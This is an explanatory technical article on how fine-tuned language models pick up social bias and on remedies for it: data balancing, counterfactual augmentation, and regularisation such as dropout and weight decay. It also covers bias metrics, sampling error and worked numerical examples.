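# Data balancing and training-time regularisation against social bias in fine-tuned language models

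## How fine-tuning picks up social bias, and the two kinds of remedy

Fine-tuning means training a general-purpose model further on a smaller body of text for a particular job, such as screening comments or answering customers. If that text mentions women and men unevenly, or keeps putting one religion next to words about violence, the finished model tends to reproduce the pattern. Developers can reduce this bias during fine-tuning in two ways. Data balancing changes the text so that social groups appear equally often or in similar contexts. Training-time regularisation constrains how the model learns, without changing the text.

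Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". Pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage of training, repeats this prediction over billions of words. Each time, the training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside its neural network, to make that word more probable in that context. Other models learn by filling gaps, using the words on either side. Stanford's teaching slides, *Masked Language Models*, use the sentence "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully blue" with "water" and "is" blanked out. *BERT* (2018), which introduced the best-known model of this type, calls the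 method masked language modelling. Research on bias often uses BERT and its relatives because a gap makes it easy to compare the probabilities of "he" and "she".

Fine-tuning continues training from the weights that pre-training produced. *BERT* describes an approach that adjusts all of these weights and adds only a few new ones for the task. The model may keep predicting words, or it may learn to predict labels such as "toxic" and "non-toxic". Instruction tuning, which turns a raw model into an assistant, is also a form of fine-tuning. The model learns to predict, word by word, the answers in a large collection of instructions and answers.

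Training works by lowering a number called the loss, which for a single word is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. A probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training loss is the average over the examples from which the model learns, and validation loss is the average over examples that the developers held back, usually from the same source. *Detecting Bias in Large Language Models* (Lee and Chung, 2024) reports a training loss of 1.31 and a validation loss of 1.73 for a Korean version of BERT fine-tuned on online comments, with a tenth of the data held back. If these are averages per hidden word, the model typically gave the correct word a probability of about 27% in the training text and 18% in the held-back text. Some gap is normal, but when validation loss stops falling while training loss continues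 to fall, the model is overfitting, which means that it is memorising its examples instead of learning patterns that hold elsewhere.

A low validation loss is not evidence of low bias, and a less biased model can even have a higher loss. Suppose that, in both the training data and the held-out data, 90 out of 100 sentences beginning "The nurse said that" continue with "she" and 10 with "he". A model that predicts "she" with probability 0.9 and "he" with probability 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33 on that word, while a model that gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. The second model has the higher loss because the held-out data has the same skew as the training data.

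### Frequency skew and association skew

A group term is a word that names or signals a social group, such as "woman", "he" or "Muslim". The use of group terms in text can be uneven in two ways, and choosing a remedy requires distinguishing them.

Frequency skew means that one group's terms occur more often than another's. In match reports from a men's football league, for example, "he" is common and "she" is rare. Association skew means that a group's terms occur disproportionately with certain other words or labels, however often they occur overall. A hospital newsletter might mention men and women equally often but still use "he" near "surgeon" and "she" near "nurse". Two invented corpora of a thousand sentences each show that either skew can exist without the other.

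| | Corpus A: frequency skew only | Corpus B: association skew only |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with "he" | 800 | 500 |
| Sentences with "she" | 200 | 500 |
| "He" sentences that mention a doctor | 80 (10%) | 90 (18%) |
| "She" sentences that mention a doctor | 20 (10%) | 10 (2%) |
| Share of doctor sentences that have "he" | 80% | 90% |
| Share of all other sentences that have "he" | 80% | 46% |

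A model that reproduced either corpus would fill the gap in a sentence about a doctor with "he", so that sentence alone can't show which skew is responsible. The last row shows the difference. The preference for "he" appears throughout corpus A, whether or not a doctor is mentioned, but in corpus B it appears only when one is.

The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi et al., 2024) defines two fairness conditions that match this distinction. "Equal social group associations" requires a neutral word to be equally likely whichever group the text mentions, so that $P(\text{doctor} \mid \text{he}) = P(\text{doctor} \mid \text{she})$. "Equal neutral associations" requires the terms for different groups to be equally likely in a neutral context, so that $P(\text{he} \mid \text{doctor}) = P(\text{she} \mid \text{doctor})$. A model that copied corpus A would meet only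 the first condition, and one that copied corpus B would meet neither.

Real data sets tend to mix skewed word frequencies with harmful associations, and Lee and Chung's Korean comments contain a fairly clean case of each. Terms for women occurred 281 times and terms for men 134 times, a ratio of about two to one. "White" and "black", used of people, were nearly level at 86 and 97, but the words around "black" were often harmful. The model seems to have picked up both patterns. In the pre-training text, words for men had outnumbered words for women by five to two, and the pre-trained model favoured the male term in the researchers' test sentences. After fine-tuning on data with the opposite imbalance, it favoured the female term. The racial preference also flipped, from "white" to "black", which Lee and Chung attributed to the harmful words around "black". The evidence is thin, coming from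 one fine-tuned model and one sentence template for each comparison. Comments collected for their offensiveness probably also differ from the pre-training text in what they say about women, so the word counts may not fully explain the gender flip.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) explains that a machine-learning system will often learn the simplest associations that predict its labels, whether they are meaningful or accidental. The paper lists several sources of accidental associations, including the make-up of the user population, the prejudices of the people who label the data, and the procedure for choosing which items to label. Pre-training has usually introduced some bias already. Jurafsky and Martin point out that repeated exposure to sentences like "The professor said that he" can lead a model to associate professors with male pronouns. Fine-tuning can then strengthen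 such associations even when the task has nothing to do with gender. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that as BERT learned to judge whether two sentences have similar meanings, its associations between gender and profession grew along with its accuracy.

### Bias and harm

Gallegos and colleagues define social bias as disparate treatment or outcomes between groups that arise from historical and structural inequalities of power. They stress that the term is normative, so applying it involves a judgement about what is wrong. A narrower definition is more practical for choosing and testing a remedy. It defines social bias as a measurable difference in how a model treats social groups, whether or not that difference harms anyone.

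*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows why the measured bias and the harm need separate names, since the same model can harm different people, or no one, depending on how a website uses its scores. For example, a toxicity classifier might give high scores to any comment containing the word "gay". If the website deletes every comment above a certain score, it harms people who want to write about being gay. If moderators instead use the score to decide which comments to review first, before publication, comments containing the word may be published sooner while other commenters wait. If the website publishes all reviewed comments in one batch, the bias may not affect any commenter.

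Gallegos and colleagues divide the harm from social bias into two broad types. Representational harm occurs in the text a model produces, as when it associates "Muslim" with "terrorist" or produces worse language for one group than for another. Allocational harm occurs in the distribution of jobs, care or other resources, as when a system for screening CVs repeats past hiring inequities. The first can contribute to the second, but showing that a remedy reduces bias in a model's text does not show that it makes the model's decisions more equal.

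### Where the two remedies came from

Dixon and colleagues also gave the classic demonstration of the data-side remedy. They used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Classifiers trained on these comments gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to statements like "I am a gay man" because some identity terms were overrepresented in toxic comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, "homosexual" in 0.8% against 0.2%, and "queer" in 0.3% against 0.06%. For "atheist" and "feminist" the two figures were almost the same. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the researchers' held-out set, then well over half of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic.

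To weaken the association, they added non-toxic text containing the worst-affected terms until each term's toxic share matched that of the whole data set. They did this separately for short and long comments, since toxic comments tend to be short and their models were sensitive to length. They took the new text, 4,620 items in all, from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be non-toxic. Raters labelled 1,000 items as a check and agreed with this in 99.5% of cases. By rough arithmetic from the published percentages, about 640 comments contained "gay" and some 370 of those were toxic, so bringing the toxic share down to a tenth would take around 3,200 harmless additions. The word would then be about six times as common as before, so the method corrects association skew but increases frequency skew.

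To check that any improvement came from the content of the added text rather than the amount, Dixon and colleagues trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen pieces of article text added. They trained each version ten times. They tested the models on held-out comments and on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into fixed templates. In the results below, AUC is the probability that a model scores a random toxic comment higher than a random non-toxic one. The error gaps are the sum of the absolute differences between each identity term's error rate and the overall rate, so lower is better.

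| Measure | Original data | Random additions | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Gap in false positives | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Gap in false negatives | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

Balancing cut the gap in false positives (harmless sentences wrongly flagged) by 29%, with almost no loss of general accuracy. The random additions did not help. These results are good evidence that the skew in the data caused a large part of the bias, though much of the gap remained. They are weaker evidence about fine-tuned language models, because the classifiers were convolutional networks, an older and simpler design, with no pre-trained language model that might have brought its own associations.

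Later work on the data side often swaps group terms instead of collecting new text. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds a copy of each relevant sentence with these terms swapped, such as "she" for "he". In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and Liu (2026) warn that crude swaps can produce unrealistic text and damage a model's command of language, and propose adding context and filtering out poor sentences.

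The training-side remedy comes instead from work on overfitting that did not concern social groups. Dropout is the best-known example. Hinton and Srivastava (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, switched off a random half of a network's internal units for each training example, so that no unit could come to depend on a few particular others. All the units are active again after training. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, reported gains from the method in tasks ranging from speech recognition to computational biology.

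Weight decay, an older method, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the data keep reinforcing it. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, proved that in a linear network this selects the smallest weight vector that solves the problem and suppresses its irrelevant components. An L2 penalty also keeps weights small, by adding $\frac{\lambda'}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\lambda'$ sets the strength. The two methods are identical under plain gradient descent. The penalty adds $\lambda'\theta$ to the gradient, so with a learning rate of $\alpha$ each step subtracts $\alpha\lambda'\theta$ from the weights, which is weight decay at the rate $\lambda = \alpha\lambda'$.

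An L2 penalty and weight decay are not equivalent under Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales each weight's update according to the size of its past gradients. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed that Adam scales the L2 penalty along with the rest of the update, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than they should. Their variant, AdamW, applies the decay separately and at the same rate to every weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical setting for large language models. Software libraries have often called an L2 penalty "weight decay", so the term may refer to either method in a paper or configuration file.

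Dropout, L2 penalties and weight decay are generic regularisers, meaning that they constrain training without any information about social groups. Webster and colleagues tried dropout against bias because it randomly interrupts BERT's attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each word in a sentence influences the model's treatment of the others. They reasoned that these interruptions might weaken learned links between words, including gendered ones. When they raised the dropout rates during an extra round of pre-training, BERT's gendered correlations fell on most of their measures. This method doesn't require a list of group terms, but the experiment changed dropout in pre-training, so the result may not hold for developers who raise it only during fine-tuning. Developers who do have such a list can also use a targeted penalty, an extra term in the loss that grows when the model treats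 groups differently.

The choice of remedy depends on the source of the bias. If a classifier flags "gay" because the word appears with insults in the fine-tuning comments, better data addresses the cause directly. If the model learned to associate professors with men during pre-training, that association may remain even after a developer balances all the fine-tuning text. Dropout and weight decay were designed to discourage patterns that fail on new data, but they may not discourage a social stereotype, which may be as predictive on the held-out comments as on the training ones.

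## Measuring the skew and the bias before choosing a remedy

A biased prediction doesn't reveal whether the model learned the bias in pre-training or in fine-tuning, so a developer has to measure both the data and the model. The procedure has five steps:

1. Build a list of terms for each group.
2. Count those terms in the fine-tuning data.
3. Count the words and labels that occur with them.
4. Score the pre-trained model for bias.
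5. Score a plain fine-tuning control, which is a copy of the model fine-tuned in the same way on the unaltered data.

### Counting the skew in the data

Every count depends on the word lists. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, give criteria for these lists. Each word should clearly refer to one group or its members, and to no other group. This excludes most personal names, as well as words linked to a group only by a stereotype, such as "nurse" for women. To build their gender lists, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for candidates, dropped those that never occurred in their corpus and checked the most frequent ones by hand. They kept 142 of 324 pairs of terms. The rejected words included "manager" as a male term and, in the lists for religion, "European" as a Christian one.

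A word list used only for counting can be short. In a corpus of 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, news and Wikipedia, once the gender lists reached 30 words, adding another changed the measured skew by less than 0.00001. Longer lists are more useful for finding the individual sentences that need changing.

Görge and colleagues measure frequency skew with the Demographic Representation score, which compares each group's share of the group terms with an equal share:

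$$DR = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}-\frac{1}{M}\right|$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of terms for group $i$ and $M$ is the number of groups. The corpus contained 235,461 female terms and 592,243 male terms, or 28% and 72%. Each share is about 22 percentage points from one half, so the score is 0.216. A score of zero means equal representation, and the maximum is $1-1/M$, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.8 for five. Because the maximum depends on the number of groups, scores for different numbers of groups should be compared only as shares of their maximum. The same corpus scored 0.409 for five religions, which is about half of the maximum, compared with 43% for gender. If equal shares are the wrong target, a developer can replace $1/M$ with each group's share of the population.

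For Lee and Chung's Korean comments, this formula gives 0.18 for gender but only 0.03 for "white" and "black", although the words around "black" were often harmful. Finding skew in the surrounding words requires the third step. One suitable measure is the co-occurrence bias score from the survey by Gallegos and colleagues, $\log \frac{P(w \mid A_i)}{P(w \mid A_j)}$, where $P(w \mid A_i)$ is the probability of the word $w$ near terms for group $i$. In the invented corpus A, "doctor" occurred in 10% of both the "he" and the "she" sentences, so the score is $\log 1 = 0$. In corpus B, it occurred in 18% of the "he" sentences and 2% of the "she" sentences, so the score is $\log 9 = 2.2$.

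If the fine-tuning data have labels, the developer should also compare how often each group's examples carry each label. *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT* (Ahn and Oh, 2021) did this for a public set of comments labelled for toxicity. Between 4% and 8% of the training comments that named Afghanistan, Iraq or Iran were toxic, compared with 2% to 3% for France, Ireland and Italy. A BERT classifier trained on these comments wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of the harmless test comments naming the first three countries, and 2% to 3% of those naming the others. The label counts predicted which countries would have higher error rates, but not the exact order, since Iran had the highest toxic share in training and Afghanistan had the highest error rate.

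### Scoring the language model

Intrinsic bias is bias in a language model's word predictions or in its representations, the lists of numbers it computes for words and sentences. Downstream bias is bias in the decisions of a system built on the model. Most research on fine-tuning and bias reports at least one of five intrinsic scores.

The log-probability bias score comes from Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. They gave BERT a sentence such as "___ is a programmer" and recorded the probability of "he" in the gap. They then hid "programmer" as well and recorded the probability of "he" again, which shows how much the model favours that word without any information about the job. The score divides one probability by the other, takes the logarithm, and subtracts the same quantity for "she":

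$$\text{LPBS} = \log\frac{p(\text{he}\mid\text{programmer})}{p_{\text{prior}}(\text{he})}-\log\frac{p(\text{she}\mid\text{programmer})}{p_{\text{prior}}(\text{she})}$$

Dividing by the prior makes the score respond to association skew and largely ignore frequency skew. A model that copied corpus A would choose "he" 80% of the time with or without the word "doctor", so the score is $\log\frac{0.8}{0.8} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.2} = 0$. For corpus B it is $\log\frac{0.9}{0.5} - \log\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 2.2$. A developer who equalises the number of "he" and "she" sentences may therefore see no change in this score even if the remedy worked. The developer should report the priors too, since their log ratio measures frequency skew and is 1.4 for corpus A and zero for corpus B. Lee and Chung used the log-probability bias score for gender, which is another reason to doubt that word counts alone produced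 the change they found.

The correction for the prior is imperfect. Kurita and colleagues found that 80.0% of a list of positive traits and 78.9% of negative traits were more strongly associated with "he" than with "she", which suggests that some general preference for "he" remained. Rare group terms cause a more serious problem, because models estimate very small probabilities poorly. If the true prior is one in 100,000 and the model gives one in a million, the error adds 2.3 to the log ratio, more than the whole effect in corpus B. *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (2022) abandoned the method because scores for rare words became so large that they outweighed the rest.

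The categorical bias score, introduced by Ahn and Oh, extends the idea to more than two groups. It takes the log ratio for every group, calculates the variance across groups, and averages the result over all the test sentences:

$$\text{CBS} = \frac{1}{|T||A|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{a \in A}\text{Var}_{n \in N}\left(\log\frac{p(n \mid a,t)}{p_{\text{prior}}(n \mid t)}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the set of sentence templates, $A$ the set of attributes such as "enemy", and $N$ the set of group terms. Suppose the word "enemy" doubles the probability of one country's name, leaves a second unchanged and halves a third. The natural logs of these ratios are 0.69, 0 and −0.69, and their variance, which is the score, is 0.32. If the third ratio were 0.005, the score would be 7.2, so one name with a badly estimated ratio can dominate it. The score has no upper limit, and Ahn and Oh's results ran from 0.56 to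 392.9. Lee and Chung used the same name for a different formula, an average of absolute differences between probabilities, so their figures are not comparable with Ahn and Oh's.

SEAT, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, uses representations instead of word probabilities. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, put names and attributes into bland sentences such as "This is Katie." They compared the model's representations of these sentences by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For each name sentence $w$, $s(w)$ is its average similarity to one set of attributes (career words, say) minus its average similarity to another (family words). The effect size for two sets of names, $X$ and $Y$, is

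$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\,s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\,s(y)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

If two male names have $s$ values of 0.10 and 0.06 and two female names have 0.02 and −0.02, the means differ by 0.08, the standard deviation is 0.052, and $d$ is 1.55. Dividing all four values by ten would leave $d$ unchanged, so a remedy could weaken every association tenfold without reducing the effect size. SEAT results can also differ between similar tests. When May and colleagues tested BERT for an association between gender and maths versus the arts, the result was highly significant ($p = 0.00001$), but replacing maths with science gave $p = 0.14$.

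### Stereotype scores and sampling error

Crowdworkers in the United States wrote the test items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) gives the model three ways to complete a sentence. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (a stereotype), "determined" (an anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, and the ideal is 50%. A separate language modelling score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives a meaningful option a higher probability than the unrelated one.

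The language modelling score is essential because a model that chose at random would get a perfect stereotype score of 50%. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, point out that a remedy may therefore seem to reduce bias only because it has made the model worse at language. Nadeem and colleagues combine the two scores as

$$\text{icat} = \text{lms}\times\frac{\min(ss,\,100-ss)}{50}$$

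where $ss$ is the stereotype score and $lms$ the language modelling score. A model with a stereotype score of 60 and a language modelling score of 85 gets 68, and a random model gets 50. Other versions exist. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) counts which of the three options the model picks and reverses the scale, so that zero is best. A random model would pick a meaningful option two times in three and get 0.33, which looks better than the 50 out of 100 it gets from the original formula.

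*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) compares sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" and the same sentence with "mansions". The method hides each shared word in turn, adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to those words, and counts how often the stereotyping sentence gets the higher total. The ideal is again 50%. Scoring only the shared words prevents a sentence from scoring higher merely because its group term is common. Meade and colleagues instead scored the words that differ, which makes the result more sensitive to frequency skew. BERT's stereotype score on the religion items was 71.4% with the original method and 62.9% with theirs.

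There are only 105 religion items, so those two percentages stand for 75 and 66 items. The standard error of a percentage is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 4.9 percentage points for $p = 0.5$ and $n = 105$. An unbiased model could therefore easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%.

| CrowS-Pairs items | Number | Standard error near 50% | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,508 | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points |
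| Race | 516 | 2.2 points | ±4.3 points |
| Gender | 262 | 3.1 points | ±6.1 points |
| Religion | 105 | 4.9 points | ±9.6 points |
| Disability | 60 | 6.5 points | ±12.7 points |

Comparing two models on the same items is more precise, because only the items on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose a remedy switches 14 of the 105 religion items from the stereotype to the anti-stereotype and 6 the other way. The score falls by 8 items, or 7.6 points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{20}/105$, or 4.3 points, so even this fall could be due to chance.

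Larger numbers would not solve every problem. Annotators who rechecked samples for Nangia and colleagues judged 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items valid, compared with 62% of the StereoSet items. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that the short, isolated sentences in CrowS-Pairs can't capture bias that emerges over a longer passage. May and colleagues, like Meade and colleagues, warn that such tests can reveal bias but can't show that a model has none.

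### Scoring the decisions of the finished system

A true positive rate is the share of the cases belonging to a category that a system correctly puts there. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from 397,340 online biographies, and for each of 28 occupations they calculated the gap between women and men:

$$\text{Gap}_y = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{female},\,Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{male},\,Y=y)$$

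where $Y$ is the true occupation and $\hat{Y}$ the predicted one. If a classifier recognises 60% of female surgeons and 75% of male surgeons, the gap is −15 points. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that such a gap worsens an existing imbalance. If women are 20% of surgeons, they will be only 17% of the surgeons whom this classifier recognises.

The false positive rate is the share of cases outside a category that the system wrongly puts into it, and the gap is again the difference between groups. This is the natural measure for toxicity filters, which typically do harm by removing innocent comments. Ahn and Oh found an 11-point gap between comments naming Afghanistan and comments naming Italy. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) separates this ordinary gap from a causal one, the average change in the error rate when only the person's gender changes.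 A classifier can have no causal gap and still make more errors about women if their biographies differ from men's in other ways.

Researchers need to summarise the gaps across 28 occupations, and the choice of summary can change the conclusion. For example, gaps of −15, 5 and 10 points average zero because the positive and negative values cancel. *What's in a Name?* (2019) avoids this by taking the root mean square, which here is 10.8 points, and also reports the largest gap. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes another common summary, the correlation between each occupation's gap and its share of women. A remedy that halved every gap would leave this correlation unchanged, because it measures how closely the gaps follow the share of women and not how large they are.

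De-Arteaga and colleagues' experiment also shows a limit of word lists. When they deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies, the correlation fell only from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74. Other words evidently carried information about gender, and a count of group terms would miss them.

### How well the scores agree

An intrinsic score is a poor substitute for a downstream one. Kurita and colleagues compared their intrinsic bias score with BERT's performance at working out whom a pronoun refers to. The system more often left a female pronoun unlinked to anyone in the sentence when the topic was more strongly associated with men. Kurita and colleagues called the two measures "highly correlated". The correlation was statistically significant, but the coefficient was only 0.207, so one ranking accounted for about 4% of the variation in the other (0.207 squared).

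Later evidence for a link between bias in representations and bias in downstream tasks is no stronger. Gallegos and colleagues' survey cites six studies that found weak or inconsistent relationships, including one by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues that found no reliable correlation. Delobelle and colleagues, cited in the same survey, recommend avoiding representation-based scores altogether and measuring bias in a specific downstream task instead. Intrinsic scores can also disagree with one another. Meade and colleagues found no significant gender bias in GPT-2 on any of six SEAT tests, but its StereoSet gender score was 62.7%. In 2025 Görge and colleagues still described the correlation between bias measures as poor, partly because different benchmarks test different abilities. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) adds that template scores alone can't measure how cues in the surrounding text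 affect a model's internal representation of gender.

Developers should therefore choose the score closest to the harm that concerns them. For a CV screener, that is the difference in error rates between groups on CVs, though intrinsic scores can help show where the bias came from. It helps to use the same material for both kinds of score. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) measures pronoun preferences and true positive rates for the same 28 occupations, so a disagreement between the two can't be due to a different choice of occupations.

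### Comparing three runs

The last two steps of the procedure score the pre-trained model and the plain fine-tuning control. Together with the counts, these scores point to a likely source of the bias.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The control is about as biased as the pre-trained model | The bias comes mainly from pre-training, and balancing the fine-tuning data may not remove it |
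| The control is more biased, in the direction of the skew in the data | The fine-tuning data caused the increase, and balancing addresses it directly |
| The control is more biased, but the counts show little skew | The word lists missed something, or fine-tuning strengthened an older association |
| The control is less biased | Fine-tuning alone reduced the bias, and a remedy has to improve on the lower score |

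Before fine-tuning, a model may not make any decisions on the downstream task that a developer could score for bias. The developer can instead compare intrinsic bias scores before and after fine-tuning, but the diagnosis is less certain because these scores are only weakly linked to downstream bias.

A third run, fine-tuned with the remedy, shows whether it worked. This run should be compared with the control, because its difference from the pre-trained model also includes the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. Ahn and Oh's experiments show how much the choice of comparison matters. They measured categorical bias scores, where lower is better, for BERT models in six languages before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on ordinary text, and after fine-tuning on text in which CDA had balanced the names of countries.

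| Language | Pre-trained | Plain fine-tuning control | Fine-tuned with CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.807 | 0.618 | 0.622 |
| German | 5.846 | 5.604 | 4.831 |
| Spanish | 12.370 | 10.604 | 2.271 |
| Korean | 15.293 | 6.995 | 7.458 |
| Turkish | 8.326 | 3.742 | 3.847 |
| Chinese | 65.412 | 44.423 | 40.955 |

CDA seems to reduce bias in every language when compared with the pre-trained models, and it appears to halve the bias in Korean. Compared with controls that had ordinary fine-tuning, it helped clearly in Spanish and modestly in German and Chinese, but scores were slightly worse in English, Korean and Turkish. Görge and colleagues applied the same design to larger models and recommend it for any evaluation of this kind. The control should also train on a similar amount of text, since CDA can nearly double a data set.

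Each of the two fine-tuned versions needs several runs with different random seeds. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different bias scores, because the seed determines such things as the order of the examples, the starting values of any new weights and the units that dropout switches off. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, the difference between one remedy run and one control run has a standard error of 2.8 points. With five runs of each, the standard error of the difference between their means falls to 1.3. Lee and Chung used one seed, so it is impossible to tell from their results how much of a change was due to chance. Extra seeds do not reduce the sampling error of a small benchmark, because every run is tested on the same 105 questions.

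Finally, developers should report validation loss separately for text about each group, because the overall average mostly reflects the group that appears most often. Suppose 90% of the held-out text is about men and 10% is about women, and the loss starts at 2.00 for both. If a remedy lowers it to 1.98 on the text about men and raises it to 2.10 on the text about women, the average still falls to 1.99. Lee and Chung reported a slightly lower validation loss with dropout, but only as an overall figure. It also helps to separate the loss on the group terms from the loss on the other words. As in the nurse example, a less biased model can have a higher loss on the pronoun, so a higher loss on the rest of the sentence is a better sign of damage.

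## What each remedy does to a skewed word association

A model with a single weight can be solved by hand, and it shows what each remedy does to an association such as the one between "nurse" and "she". The example uses two new invented corpora. As before, A has only frequency skew and B has only association skew. Every sentence mentions either a nurse or an engineer and refers to that person as "he" or "she".

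| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse sentences with "she" | 50 of 150 | 80 of 100 |
| Engineer sentences with "she" | 50 of 150 | 20 of 100 |
| All sentences with "she" | 100 of 300 | 100 of 200 |

A model that copied corpus A would give "she" a probability of 0.33 for either job. A model that copied corpus B would give "she" a probability of 0.80 for a nurse and 0.20 for an engineer.

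### Equalising totals and swapping pronouns

Randomly deleting half of the "he" sentences in corpus A leaves about 50 sentences with each pronoun for each job, so the probability of "she" rises to 0.50. The same remedy does not change corpus B, because its pronoun totals are already equal, and the model still gives "she" a probability of 0.80 for a nurse.

Equalising totals can strengthen a stereotype. If every "he" sentence in corpus B appeared twice, the nurse sentences would contain 80 "she" and 40 "he", and the model would predict "she" with probability 0.67. Halving the "he" sentences to equalise the totals would raise that probability back to 0.80, because the surplus of "he" had been offsetting part of the association.

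CDA removes the skew from both corpora by adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped. Corpus A then has 150 "she" and 150 "he" sentences for each job, and corpus B has 100 of each. Because the job no longer gives any information about the pronoun, every prediction becomes 0.50.

Swapping gendered words can miss names and other signals of gender in real text, but it still works well in small language models. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network, an older type of language model, on a small Wikipedia corpus. They measured how much the log probability of an occupation differed between sentences beginning "He is a" and "She is a". Swapping every gendered word on their list cut the average difference by 85%, from 0.054 to 0.008. A more cautious version, which aimed to keep the text grammatical and leave phrases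 such as "Queen Elizabeth" intact, cut it by only 46%.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested the link in larger models by repeating short stretches of pre-training for the OLMo 2 models with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights. In documents that mentioned a profession for which the model showed bias, they changed every pronoun of the stereotypical gender to the other gender. They then asked the models whom a pronoun referred to in sentences mentioning two professions. The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences shrank in both models. In corpus B, such a one-way swap would completely reverse the association, since no nurse would be "she". But the OLMo models had already trained on other text, and the altered stretches lasted only 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger. The experiment is good evidence that pronouns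 near professions cause some of the bias, but it doesn't show what a balanced swap would achieve in fine-tuning.

### What an L2 penalty does

The one-weight model takes an input $x$, which is $+1$ for a nurse and $-1$ for an engineer, and predicts

$$P(\text{she}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-wx}}$$

The weight $w$ is the association. At zero, both predictions are 0.50, and as $w$ grows, the model predicts "she" more often for nurses and less often for engineers. On corpus B, the average loss with an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda'$ is

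$$0.8\ln(1+e^{-w})+0.2\ln(1+e^{w})+\frac{\lambda'}{2}w^2$$

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which gives

$$0.8-P(\text{she}\mid\text{nurse})=\lambda' w$$

The left side is the data's pull towards a larger weight, and the right side is the penalty's pull towards zero. Without a penalty, the two sides are equal at $w=\ln 4=1.386$, which gives a prediction of 0.80. With $\lambda'=0.01$, the weight falls to 1.307 and the prediction to 0.79. With $\lambda'=0.1$, they fall to 0.897 and 0.71.

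A stronger penalty shrinks the association further but never removes it. At a weight of zero, the penalty exerts no pull, while the data still pull the weight upward with a force of $0.8-0.5=0.3$, so the weight settles above zero for any finite $\lambda'$. Even $\lambda'=1$ leaves the prediction at 0.56. In a real network, a penalty that strong would also shrink the weights that link nurses to hospitals, because an L2 penalty applies to weights whether they encode a stereotype or useful knowledge. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) similarly concluded, for image classifiers trained on data with misleading cues, that strong regularisation is unnecessary and that suitable weight decay can give a small improvement.

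A targeted penalty avoids this problem by acting only on the difference between groups. One version penalises the squared log odds of "she" over "he" for each job. In the one-weight model, those log odds are $w$ for a nurse and $-w$ for an engineer, so the formula is the same as the L2 penalty. In a larger model, the developer could raise the targeted penalty's strength to 10, bringing the prediction to 0.51, without directly shrinking the other weights.

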